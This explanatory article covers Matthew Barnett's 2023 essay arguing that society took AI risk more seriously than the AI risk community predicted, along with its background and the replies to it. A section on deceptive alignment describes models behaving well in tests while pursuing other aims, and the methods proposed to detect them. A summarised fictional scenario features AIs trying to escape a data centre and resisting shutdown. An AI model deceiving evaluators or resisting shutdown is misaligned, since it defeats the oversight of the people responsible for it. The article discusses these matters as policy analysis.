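# Matthew Barnett's 2023 argument that society was taking AI risk more seriously than expected

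## What AI risk writers had predicted, and what happened in 2023

Researchers have argued for decades about whether advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A smaller debate concerns whether voters, journalists and governments would notice the danger in time and do anything useful about it. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, addressed this second question on 1 November 2023 in an essay called "My thoughts on the social response to AI risk". He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the writing on AI risk first appeared, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. He argued that many writers on AI risk had wrongly expected society to ignore the danger, and that they should now worry less about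 whether governments would regulate AI and more about how well they would do it.

Barnett was addressing the AI risk community, meaning the researchers, writers, funders and campaigners who work on catastrophic risk from AI, many of them linked to those two forums. He argued against what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, which is that society will not notice AI risk in time, or will do little about it. Barnett thought most writers left this assumption implicit in their stories about the future. But a few had argued for it openly, and their arguments are better than the label suggests.

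### The case for expecting inattention

The oldest of these predictions depends on AI improving quickly. In June 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They debated the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement helps it make the next. Yudkowsky argued that whoever first built such an AI would quickly control far more of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. According to Hanson's *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), the audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards.

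In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky pictured a "brain in a box in a basement". A small programming team would add some deep insights to the published science, develop them out of public view, and build a program smart enough to reprogram itself. He expected one project to cross a threshold and pull ahead, roughly as the ancestors of humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees, while the rest of the world still relied on unmodified human brains. He said he did not expect the decisive change to come from incremental improvements in a large existing industry.

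This is a forecast of a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability; a fast one lasts hours to months, a slow one years or more. If the world looks like the basement, public inattention needs no special explanation, since there is nothing yet for the public to attend to. (Barnett's critics later disputed whether the debate had been about this at all.)

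In June 2013 Yudkowsky made a different argument, which did not depend on AI being built in a basement. He criticized forecasts in which some event W convinces everyone of a truth X, so that they come to share the forecaster's values Y and support policy Z. One of his examples was the hope that everyone would start to take AI safety seriously as AI grew more sophisticated. He expected the public to see no difference between the newest breakthrough and Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess. People would repeat the old worry about machines taking jobs and use it to promote whatever they already wanted. A few younger scientists would accept X, but not all of them would adopt Y, and politicians would use W to argue for policies that already had backing.

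His evidence came from monetary policy. The US Federal Reserve had greatly expanded the money supply after the financial crisis, and high inflation had not followed, but members of Congress kept questioning its chairman about inflation. If legislators could not learn from such a clear case, he saw little hope that they would handle AI well. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed at the time. He replied that people had foreseen every big economic effect of technology at least a few years ahead, and he thought it very likely that AI researchers and elites would see human-level AI coming and make good-faith attempts to manage it.

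Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is the best known of these texts. Its claim is narrower than the prediction that nobody would react, which is how readers often remember it. Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky's explanation is that everyone in a group tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting.

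A fire alarm solves that problem, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. It creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. Yudkowsky granted that many warning signs, the equivalent of smoke, might precede artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth of ability. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players, might already have been one. But people could always dispute such signs, so there would be no moment when everyone agreed that it was time to act.

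Yudkowsky supported this with three criteria from articles by leading AI scientists on why AGI was far off. The scientists would believe it was near when they could personally see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, and when an AI impressed them as intelligent in ways that still seemed magical to them. He argued that none of these can give early warning. Most experts are not at the leading edge, and even those who are can be badly wrong. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Frontier engineers will always find their work hard, because they are not paid to do what has become easy. And a machine that met the last criterion would more or less be an AGI already. Years later, ChatGPT provided the kind of arguable evidence Yudkowsky had in mind. A reader commented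 under the essay that it did seem pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether that made it an AGI or the impression was wrong.

Two other claims in the essay are easier to check against events. The first, the "law of continued failure", is that an institution incompetent enough to fail massively will not become competent at the next shock, because a competent one would not have failed that way. The second is that any general panic about AI would come by coincidence, set off by a Hollywood movie and "focused on relatively trivial dangers". He advised starting work without waiting for agreement, in a passage included in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He also noted that if agreement ever came, AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would probably no longer be neglected, and those who had waited would be too late to add much.

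Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, expressed this expectation in a story, *The next decades might be wild*, published on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. In the story, transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, becomes feasible around 2036. In the 2030s hackers steal and publish a drug company's model, and someone uses it to make a pathogen and releases the pathogen at Dubai's airport, killing about 1,000 people. Legislators pass nothing major, and the incident is forgotten within a week. Another model tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre, and a medical AI resists being switched off until its operators destroy the building. Such incidents stay in the news for only a few days, as an oil spill or a crypto scam would.

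Society in Hobbhahn's story is more attentive than those episodes suggest. The public demands regulation of AI companies, as it did of banks after 2008, and governments gain popularity by passing laws that achieve almost nothing. By the 2040s, some rules do improve oversight. The story therefore contains two separate predictions, one about forgetting and one about incompetence, and evidence against the first does not count against the second.

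Stefan Schubert, a philosopher who had written on such forecasts before, replied mainly to the first. He argued that people understand oil spills, and that one spill does not make them fear an endless series of worse ones. He thought harm from a new, poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them much more. In a longer response, he also doubted that economic incentives would overpower governments as much as Hobbhahn supposed, or that official responses would be so misdirected.

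### Sleepwalk bias, and doubts among insiders

Schubert had already named the general error in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He defined sleepwalk bias as the tendency to predict disasters while underrating how hard people will work to avert them. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the Y2K computer bug. He thought laziness was part of the cause, because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to break it.

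The other cause is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker expects to happen, all things considered, while a warning is what the speaker thinks will happen unless somebody acts. "AI will kill everyone" can be either, and people switch between the two meanings. Schubert explained that they might do so because a warning about what happens if nobody acts is easy to dismiss when everyone knows that somebody will. An unconditional prediction of disaster alarms people more, and may prove false because the alarm leads them to act. He added that optimistic predictions can also prove false if they persuade people to relax.

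He did not claim that societies never sleepwalk. After readers raised cases such as the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis, he added a list of conditions that make it likelier:

- the catastrophe comes too fast for people to react;
- it is unclear whether it will happen at all, or the people who matter cannot easily observe it;
- it is visible, but not vivid enough to displace more immediate concerns;
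- conflict or free-riding gets in the way of a response;
- the problem is technically harder than it first looked.

Schubert named AGI as a possible case of the second condition, and a basement takeoff would meet the first two outright. Yudkowsky's 2011 picture is therefore not an example of sleepwalk bias by Schubert's standard. Hobbhahn's pathogen is a better example, because the disaster is public, has killed people, and leaves years to respond. Whether people overpredict sleepwalking is also less certain than the name implies. One reader pointed out that settling the question would take a representative sample of past warnings, and Schubert had only examples.

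A week after Hobbhahn's story, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Much of the community had planned to prevent a dangerous AI by building a safe one first. Grace asked why so few had considered trying to stop the dangerous one from being built, and reported never having trouble discussing the risk with strangers. The mathematician Andrew Critch, formerly of MIRI, agreed in the discussion that followed, citing years of conversations with Uber drivers and academics. Critch described the case for the risk as a simple argument that things smarter than us can outsmart us, and complained that LessWrong treated hope in outsiders as a kind of taboo.

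Others pushed back. One reader said their friends and family thought the whole idea was crazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that of course outsiders could recognise the risk, but that the question was what they did next, since many who recognised it went off to build more capable AI. Another commenter saw officials and scientists as the obstacle, and said that when President Obama asked advisers about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, they concluded that it described no immediate threat. By the end of 2022, insiders disagreed less about whether people could understand the danger than about whether understanding it would lead to anything useful.

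### The events of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, among others, signed the letter. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the request far too small, as he wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). A LessWrong reader discussing his piece reported that many people on the programmers' forum Hacker News thought the letter looked like a manoeuvre by companies that were losing the race.

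On 16 May a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who proposed that a federal agency license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. This closely matched what Yudkowsky had described in 2013. In July, however, the same subcommittee heard Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testify at length about catastrophic risks.

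Between the hearings, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no specific proposals, which no doubt made it easier to sign. Even so, these signatures fit badly with Yudkowsky's 2017 scenario, in which the heads of major AI groups would keep deriding such fears almost until the end.

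President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Most of its many pages concern civil rights, workers, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI. The part that mattered most to the AI risk community rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. Under it, Biden directed the Commerce Department to make companies developing the most powerful models report to the federal government on:

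- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from physical and digital attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No model publicly known at the time had crossed the general threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters, able in theory to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, also had to report their location and computing power. The drafters defined the models of concern partly by their potential capabilities, such as helping someone build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, or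 evading human control through deception. Biden did not require a licence to train or release a model, and failing a red-team test carried no automatic penalty. Later presidents could also revoke the order, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

Two days after the signing, the British government opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged in a joint declaration the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also mentioned problems of control and promised to cooperate on research and meet again, but they accepted no binding limits. Barnett posted his essay that evening.

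By then people who had worked on AI risk for years were comparing the order with what they would once have expected. Aaron Bergman, a writer in the effective altruism movement, asked whether it was crazy to think that five years earlier, a federal response at least this good relative to AI progress would have seemed about 1% likely. David Manheim, a policy researcher, felt the same. Leaving aside worlds where a fast takeoff happens soon or safe AI is impossible, Manheim was increasingly convinced that humanity was getting into position to deal with the risks, though it could still very well fail. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, agreed that AI had advanced faster than expected and that policy had turned out much better than expected.

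These were quick reactions to a document less than three days old, and Bergman had reconstructed the 1% in hindsight rather than quoting a forecast written down in 2018. Schubert took the figure at face value. He answered that if people thought the response was at the 99th percentile of what they had once expected, their models had been seriously wrong and they should rethink the whole subject.

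## Barnett's argument, his forecast and his advice

Schubert thought people should rethink the whole subject, and Barnett's essay was an attempt to start. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, made four claims, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others:

- Society had responded to AI risk more strongly than the AI risk community predicted.
- Progress in language models caused most of that response, and pressure from the community caused little of it.
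- Rules on AI will become stricter and wider in scope as AI becomes more powerful.
- The community should therefore put less effort into getting regulation and more into getting good regulation.

Barnett cited the events of 2023, from the pause letter to the executive order, as evidence that the response had exceeded expectations. He thought they strengthened Schubert's reply to Hobbhahn. He also stressed that governments were already holding a summit about AI while it was still relatively harmless and its economic effects were tiny. Governments had also acted before anything like the attack in Hobbhahn's story. If concern grows with the power of AI, the response in 2023 was closer to the least we should expect than to the most. But concern might not grow that way, since some technologies attract attention simply because they are new.

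Barnett inferred the cause of the response from its timing. The AI risk community had been issuing warnings for well over a decade, and governments reacted within a year of ChatGPT's release. He concluded that impressive language models had mainly prompted the response, "rather than any special push from EAs" (effective altruists). The timing is weak evidence for this, because the new models may have given long-standing campaigners an audience they had lacked. Two of the events he cited, the pause letter and the extinction statement, also came from non-profits that work on AI risk. The cause matters because Barnett was predicting what would happen by default, meaning without further effort from the AI risk community. If the community had caused most of the response, the response might weaken once its members moved on to other work.

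Barnett expected AI rules to tighten because governments had tightened the rules on many earlier technologies as their use spread. He thought popular fear of losing control would grow as AI became more capable, and that governments would come to share many, but not all, of the effective altruists' concerns. He expected governments to adopt reasonable-looking rules against the most obvious dangers, such as an AI coup, and some of those rules to fail.

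Barnett did not think that the policies of 2023 were sufficient. In the discussion under the post, he explained that he was describing how strongly society would respond over time, given the evidence and the power of AI at each point. One critic gave a 75% chance that fewer than 10% of Americans would call AI the most important problem in January 2028. Barnett answered that such a poll result would not show that regulation was weak. He was more interested in predicting how strict, good and broad the rules would be.

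Barnett's advice follows only if his argument and forecast were right. If strong regulation is coming anyway, another person demanding it changes little, but someone who understands the technology might improve the rules. Without telling anyone to relax, he asked the community to be more selective about which parts of the problem needed its special attention, and to think harder about which parts other people already had good reasons to solve.

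### The hard case: deceptive alignment

Barnett considered two ways governments could take AI seriously and still fail. First, alignment might be so difficult that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, even with excellent advisers. The right policy would then be an indefinite worldwide pause, but he saw no strong evidence that alignment was that difficult. Second, regulators might write sloppy rules that missed the hardest parts of the problem. Barnett had asked Habryka which policies he still expected governments not to adopt, and Habryka named any system of evaluations "robust to deceptive alignment".

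An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, often run before release. Evaluations are poorly suited to detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing while pursuing other aims. A model that recognised a test and behaved well in it would pass, just as a driver who intends to speed can pass a driving test by driving carefully in front of the examiner. The regulator would then be more confident without having learned whether the model was safe. A government could therefore require a great deal of testing and still miss the models that worried Habryka most.

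Barnett was unsure how high a standard Habryka had in mind. Catching every deception, however minor, is a far harder task than usually catching the most dangerous kinds. But he doubted that governments would ignore the problem, or that weak tests would quickly reassure them, and he gave three reasons:

- People think ahead, and they frequently rely on the advice of well-informed experts.
- Capabilities will rise continuously and noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to demonstrate failures in real models and study them.
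- People naturally care about AI safety, including the problem of not being killed by AI.

He had used the same reasons to doubt that governments would leave AI unregulated, and they support that conclusion better. Legislators who want to survive have a motive to demand tests, but that motive does not help them tell a good test from one that is merely reassuring. They need experts to show them the difference, and the experts need time to gather evidence, so the argument depends mostly on progress being gradual. Barnett expected researchers to build "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that others can study it, as biologists study disease in mice. If these showed that deception was very hard to catch, he thought regulators would tighten the rules. He therefore preferred to start with modest rules and adjust them rather than impose strict ones at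 once.

This was an ambitious expectation. Barnett thought governments would adopt roughly the rules that mainstream safety researchers in the LessWrong tradition would write if they were in charge. He then turned it into a forecast. He put the probability at 60–90% that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. If transformative AI arrives before 2035, his range was 75–94%. He gave these examples of tests that would count:

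- testing the model rigorously in a simulation;
- getting the model "drunk" by altering its weights, then questioning it in varied circumstances;
- asking a separate "lie detector" model to assess its answers;
- using the best available mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for hidden motives;
- making many slightly different copies, in the hope that one is honest and exposes the others.

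Most of these methods try to get around the problem that a deceptive model can behave well during a test. Altering a model's weights might disrupt its ability to keep up a pretence, and interpretability researchers would look inside the model instead of trusting its behaviour. Barnett did not claim that any of the methods was foolproof, so his forecast could come true even if deceptive models continued to pass. He also wrote a question for Manifold, a prediction betting site, that set more detailed conditions. A critic of the post bet on yes, despite expecting deceptive alignment to remain mostly unsolved in 2035.

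The same critic pointed out that the Manifold question cannot show what would happen by default, because it concerns the actual world, where the AI risk community is lobbying for such rules. Barnett replied that forecasting a world without the community's efforts had little value, because the community would almost certainly make them. That is a fair reason for choosing a question that someone can settle. A correct forecast would support his view that good rules were coming, but it would not show whether they needed the community's help.

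A small calculation, offered only as an illustration, brings out another assumption in the numbers. Take the midpoints of his ranges, 75% overall and 84.5% if transformative AI arrives before 2035, and suppose there is a 50% chance that it does. (Barnett gave only the ranges, and the 50% is an assumption.) The overall forecast is the average of the forecasts for the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. Writing *p* for the forecast if transformative AI does not arrive in time:

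0.75 = (0.5 × 0.845) + (0.5 × *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.655, or 65.5%, which is 19 points lower than the forecast for a world with transformative AI. If the chance of transformative AI is 30% instead, *p* is about 71%, and if it is 70%, *p* is about 53%. It is always below 75%, so Barnett's forecast already includes the claim that rules follow capability. The forecast also reflects a view about how fast takeoff will be. Someone who expected a fast takeoff might well give the lower forecast for a world with transformative AI, because legislators would have so little time to react.

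### Bad rules, and the problem he thought would stay neglected

Barnett said he was not incredibly optimistic about AI policy. He thought politicians rarely ignore safety risks outright but often regulate technology badly. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, with strong support from both parties, to stop illegal copying of music, films and software. One provision made it an offence to bypass the digital locks that publishers put on their products, even if the person doing so infringed no copyright. Critics have argued that this discouraged cryptography research worldwide, because researchers study protections by trying to break them. If so, the law may have made computer systems less secure while doing little to reduce illegal copying.

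Barnett admitted that it was unclear what direct lessons AI policy should take from this. A single example cannot show how often legislators make such mistakes, but it does show that attention is not enough to prevent them, because Congress was attentive and united in 1998. Similarly, a law against bypassing an AI model's safeguards could catch researchers who do so to find flaws. Barnett worried more about this kind of outcome than about inaction. He feared that governments would rush out rules based on inaccurate ideas of the risk, making AI slightly safer but doing the world great harm in other ways.

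He was therefore highly skeptical of a 2022 post that recommended slowing AI down with "stupid regulations", which its author apparently thought might be the best hope available. That proposal makes sense if disaster is likely and any delay helps, since even clumsy rules do less harm than extinction, but it makes much less sense if competent regulation is already on its way. The underlying disagreement is about how likely disaster is and how governments will behave without help.

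Barnett also criticised public advocacy, meaning campaigns to make the public more worried about AI risk, not advice to officials on the content of rules. Effective altruists had recently expressed strong support for such campaigns on their forum. Barnett preferred nuanced messages and cautious policymaking guided by experts. When a reader said that most people working on AI governance were already trying to get well-targeted policies, he agreed and said he was arguing in favour of their work. He gave less support for the idea that public campaigns do harm. The copyright law is an example of Congress misunderstanding a technology, but he did not claim that public alarm had caused this.

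The same reader complained that Barnett had been specific about which problems society would solve but vague about which it would not. Barnett then added the example of long-term value drift to the post. Even if people aligned early AI systems successfully, the values of AI systems could change over time, so that later systems cared about quite different things. Barnett called this a "hard bit" that nobody seemed close to addressing seriously. He suggested that people may have neglected it because they expected even the easier problems to require heroic effort. He was also sympathetic to the argument of Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that competition would favour selfish AI systems much as natural selection favours selfish traits.

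Value drift is a good example because Barnett's reasons for optimism about deception don't apply to it. Researchers can show a deceptive model to a legislator, and its danger to people now alive is obvious. If values change slowly across many generations of AI, researchers have no single model to test, and there may never be a frightening incident. The reader doubted that anyone could find a useful way to work on the problem yet. Barnett allowed that it might prove easy or intractable, and suggested in that case improving institutions or preventing futures with suffering on a vast scale. He also thought that the hardest parts of AI risk might be ones people had barely considered, since society is unlikely to solve a problem by default if it is difficult to notice.

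### Barnett's later views

Within six months, Barnett was worrying about too much regulation as well as bad regulation. On 25 April 2024, he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020 onwards), a page of short posts, that society usually regulates new technologies too heavily, and that he found it hard to name even one that was clearly underregulated. He saw no strong reason for AI to be an exception, and thought that if he campaigned for more regulation, he would probably push society further past the best level.

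This goes well beyond the 2023 post. Predicting excessive regulation, rather than just strong regulation, requires a view about the right amount. Barnett had such a view. He thought alignment would probably be somewhat easy, partly because GPT-4 had reasoned well about unusual ethical problems when he tested it, and he found it implausible that the model was faking. He expected AIs with different goals from ours to seek legal rights and trade with people, and thought it unlikely that any one of them could overthrow governments by surprise. He also hoped that AI would cure diseases and extend the lives of people alive today. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard could accept all of his prediction about society and still want much more regulation.

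Barnett also based his claim about other technologies on a general impression, not a count of cases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter organisms such as viruses to give them new or stronger abilities, as counterexamples. He added that AI itself was massively underregulated even if one ignored alignment. He saw a 3% chance that someone would build an AI that year that could speed up AI research tenfold, and thought a foreign power stealing it would harm the United States enough to justify strict security rules. Barnett asked why Greenblatt thought the biological research needed more regulation.

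In April 2025 Barnett left forecasting for business and, with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, announced Mechanize, a company that builds virtual work environments for training AI and aims to automate the whole economy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement in *You Better Mechanize*. Besiroglu wanted the economy automated "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*. Some effective altruists felt betrayed, because donors had funded Epoch to help people understand AI trends and some of its staff had left to speed AI up. Barnett denied that any charitable money had gone into the company.

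Mechanize would presumably lose business if strict rules slowed its customers down, so Barnett now has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. That interest cannot explain the 2023 post, which he wrote about eighteen months before the company launched, or the views on overregulation he published in 2024, but it is a reason to read his later arguments with more care.

Those later arguments contain little about regulation. In a 2025 essay, "The future of AI is already written", Mechanize's founders argued that physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies humanity develops, whatever choices people make now. Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that societies can advance some technologies ahead of others. The founders' view is hard to reconcile with Barnett's earlier confidence that governments would adjust their policies as evidence came in, unless he thinks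 that rules can make AI safer without changing what companies eventually build.

One of Barnett's ideas from 2023 survives in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), in which he, Erdil and Besiroglu criticised a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book argues that people will have only one chance to align a superintelligent AI. Barnett and colleagues answered that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, in which it can resist control in some situations but cannot take over the world. They compared this to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which cannot wipe out humanity. They argued that people will be able to observe and correct problems during those stages. This is close to Barnett's second reason for expecting good rules on deception, but in 2023 he had described regulators responding to evidence, whereas the main example in 2025 was OpenAI, which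 released its models, noticed what went wrong and fixed it in later versions.

Barnett and his co-founders called the book a poor basis for public policy but did not discuss any particular law, the 2023 post or the deception forecast. Barnett does not appear to have publicly revised that forecast in 2025 or 2026.

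## Replies on what caused the response and whether it would be enough

Many people who replied to Barnett's 2023 post admitted they had underestimated governments. They disagreed with him about why governments had acted, whether regulation could prevent a catastrophe, and what the AI risk community should do next.

### Who deserved the credit

One LessWrong commenter objected that the policies of 2023 did not "just happen". People had worked hard for them, many of them from the AI risk community, and the commenter thought the world would otherwise be in a very different position. Barnett had concluded that the community could move some of its effort elsewhere, but the commenter drew almost the opposite lesson, that trying to govern AI might work and the community should do more of it. Another commenter agreed and expected that more advocates would be needed as lobbying against regulation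 grew.

Under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett's post, Ulrik Horn mentioned a ranking of think tanks working on AI that placed the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above Chatham House, the long-established British foreign policy institute. Siebe Rozendal warned against relying on the ranking, since some little-known institutes also did well in it. He offered a better argument, that the community had spent years making the case for taking AI risk seriously respectable, so Bengio and Hinton could easily read up on it and then speak openly. If that is right, the community contributed even to events its members did not organise, which makes its share of the credit hard to measure.

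A third commenter proposed testing the claim by looking at China, where worries about extinction had less influence. China had still regulated deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and had required generative AI developers to evaluate their training data and red-team their models' outputs. The commenter added that the European Union had created its AI Act before such worries were widespread.

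Research on the Chinese rules largely supports this. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) explains that the first two sets of rules began with the Communist Party's concern about what people see online. Toutiao, an app that chose news stories by algorithm, threatened the party's ability to set a single narrative, and popular face-swap videos drew officials' attention to deepfakes. Regulators later added protections for gig workers, after a magazine article about the dangers facing food delivery drivers caused a public outcry. They completed the recommendation rules in December 2021 and the deepfake rules in November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) writes that regulators drafted the generative AI rules in response to chatbots like ChatGPT, and that controlling information was a central goal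 of all three measures.

China's example therefore supports Barnett's claim that governments will regulate AI by default. It is much weaker evidence for his claim that they will come to share many of effective altruists' concerns, because the Chinese rules mostly address other dangers. The commenter who proposed the comparison conceded that China's red-teaming standard did not focus on catastrophic risks. China also had some exposure to the community's ideas. Sheehan found that Chinese academics, journalists and companies closely followed foreign debates about AI, and another commenter cited a 2019 Chinese white paper that raised concerns about algorithms improving themselves.

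The European case is more mixed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, but people who worked on catastrophic risk tried to change it within months. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the pause letter, published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) that August. Six days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published their own comments, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (2021). In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute argued in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) for regulating general-purpose systems, which people can use for many tasks.

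The rules on those systems matter most for catastrophic risk, so the community had some part in shaping the section of the Act it cared about. But researchers from the AI Now Institute and other groups, including Timnit Gebru, also argued against exempting general-purpose AI, and many of them were better known for work on present harms. The community may have more influence over how officials enforce the Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reports that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism.

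The community's influence is clearest in the 2023 executive order. The commenter who raised China thought worries about extinction had "acutely influenced" its key provisions. Without those worries, the commenter would have expected something closer to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 White House document about harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, gave the Senate six recommendations. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed that owners of large computing clusters report them to the government. He also proposed security rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that Biden adopted. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the Republican senator Ted Cruz told RAND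 that the order captured all six recommendations. Cruz, who opposed the order as a plan to control speech, overstated the match. Alstott went further than the order did, since he wanted independent assessors to examine the most powerful models and suggested that the government could hold back unsafe ones.

RAND had financial ties to the community. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, lists a $10.5 million gift in October 2023, the month after the testimony, in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, now RAND's chief executive, recruited Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre to help write AI policy while Matheny worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022. The centre depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for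 its funding. Buchanan replied that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the funding does not show that donors dictated policy.

Biden had his own reasons to act. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, report that he had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and believed the government had responded too late to social media. He also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David about a rogue AI. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that a Hollywood film would set off any panic, but an aide implied this one only added to Biden's existing concerns. Labour and civil rights groups also pressed the White House, and Barack Obama helped with the order, according to ABC News.

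Most likely, ChatGPT and Biden's own interest led to an executive order in 2023, and people close to the AI risk community helped decide what it required of the most powerful models. If so, Barnett was right about the timing but gave the community too little credit for the order's content. That mostly supports his advice, because the community's clearest success came from experts advising officials, the kind of work he recommended.

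His forecast about deception tests cannot settle the dispute, because it does not describe what would have happened without the community's lobbying. Evidence about that has to come from imperfect comparisons, such as China, or from records of who proposed what.

### Whether regulation could be enough

One commenter doubted that governments would adopt good tests for deceptive alignment, because nobody knew how to write them. Researchers use "deception" for several different behaviours, and each may need its own test. The commenter expected that, without much better interpretability, catching even the easy cases would take very burdensome testing. Model organisms might not reveal every dangerous kind of deception early enough for lawmakers to respond.

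SammyDMartin was more hopeful because, within a week of Barnett's post, the British government had said that its new AI Safety Institute would develop evaluations for abilities such as deceiving human operators and replicating autonomously. SammyDMartin thought this disproved the fear that officials would ignore deception. SammyDMartin also thought the institute's plan to work with Apollo Research, whose staff took the harder versions of the problem seriously, nearly disproved the fear that superficial tests would reassure officials. The first conclusion is fair, at least for Britain, but the second is weaker because a government can hire people who understand a problem and still lose patience before they solve it.

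Barnett had said it was unproven that deception would resist almost every solution normal regulation could offer. Another reader objected to this standard of proof, replying that of course it was unproven and that Barnett needed to show it was unlikely. This is a strong reply, because a lack of proof that a possibly fatal problem is fatal isn't enough reason to move people away from it. Barnett was counting on regulators to tighten the rules as evidence of the difficulty grew.

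One commenter doubted that governments would effectively restrain AI companies, because of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to oversee it. The commenter pointed out that oil and drug companies are regulated on paper but often do much as they like, and that governments had taken decades to restrain the makers of tobacco and asbestos, whose dangers were much easier to understand than those of AI.

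Later accounts of lobbying give the objection some support. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors lobbying, reports that French, German and Italian officials met technology companies in October 2023. That December, EU negotiators removed most of the binding duties that the European Parliament had proposed for general-purpose AI. A study by the same group and LobbyControl found that companies had also weakened the rules for advanced AI in a code of practice under the Act (reported in Kroet, 2025). In the United States, the Revolving Door Project, another watchdog, cites reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded President Trump in May 2026 to abandon an order regulating the most advanced models. Trump later issued a softer version.

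These groups campaign against corporate influence, and a company can weaken a law without capturing the regulator. Still, they describe companies winning at the stage where Barnett hoped experts would. His best answer is that people naturally care about not being killed by AI. An executive could profit from asbestos without breathing it, but could not escape an AI that killed everyone. That danger will restrain only executives who believe such an AI is possible.

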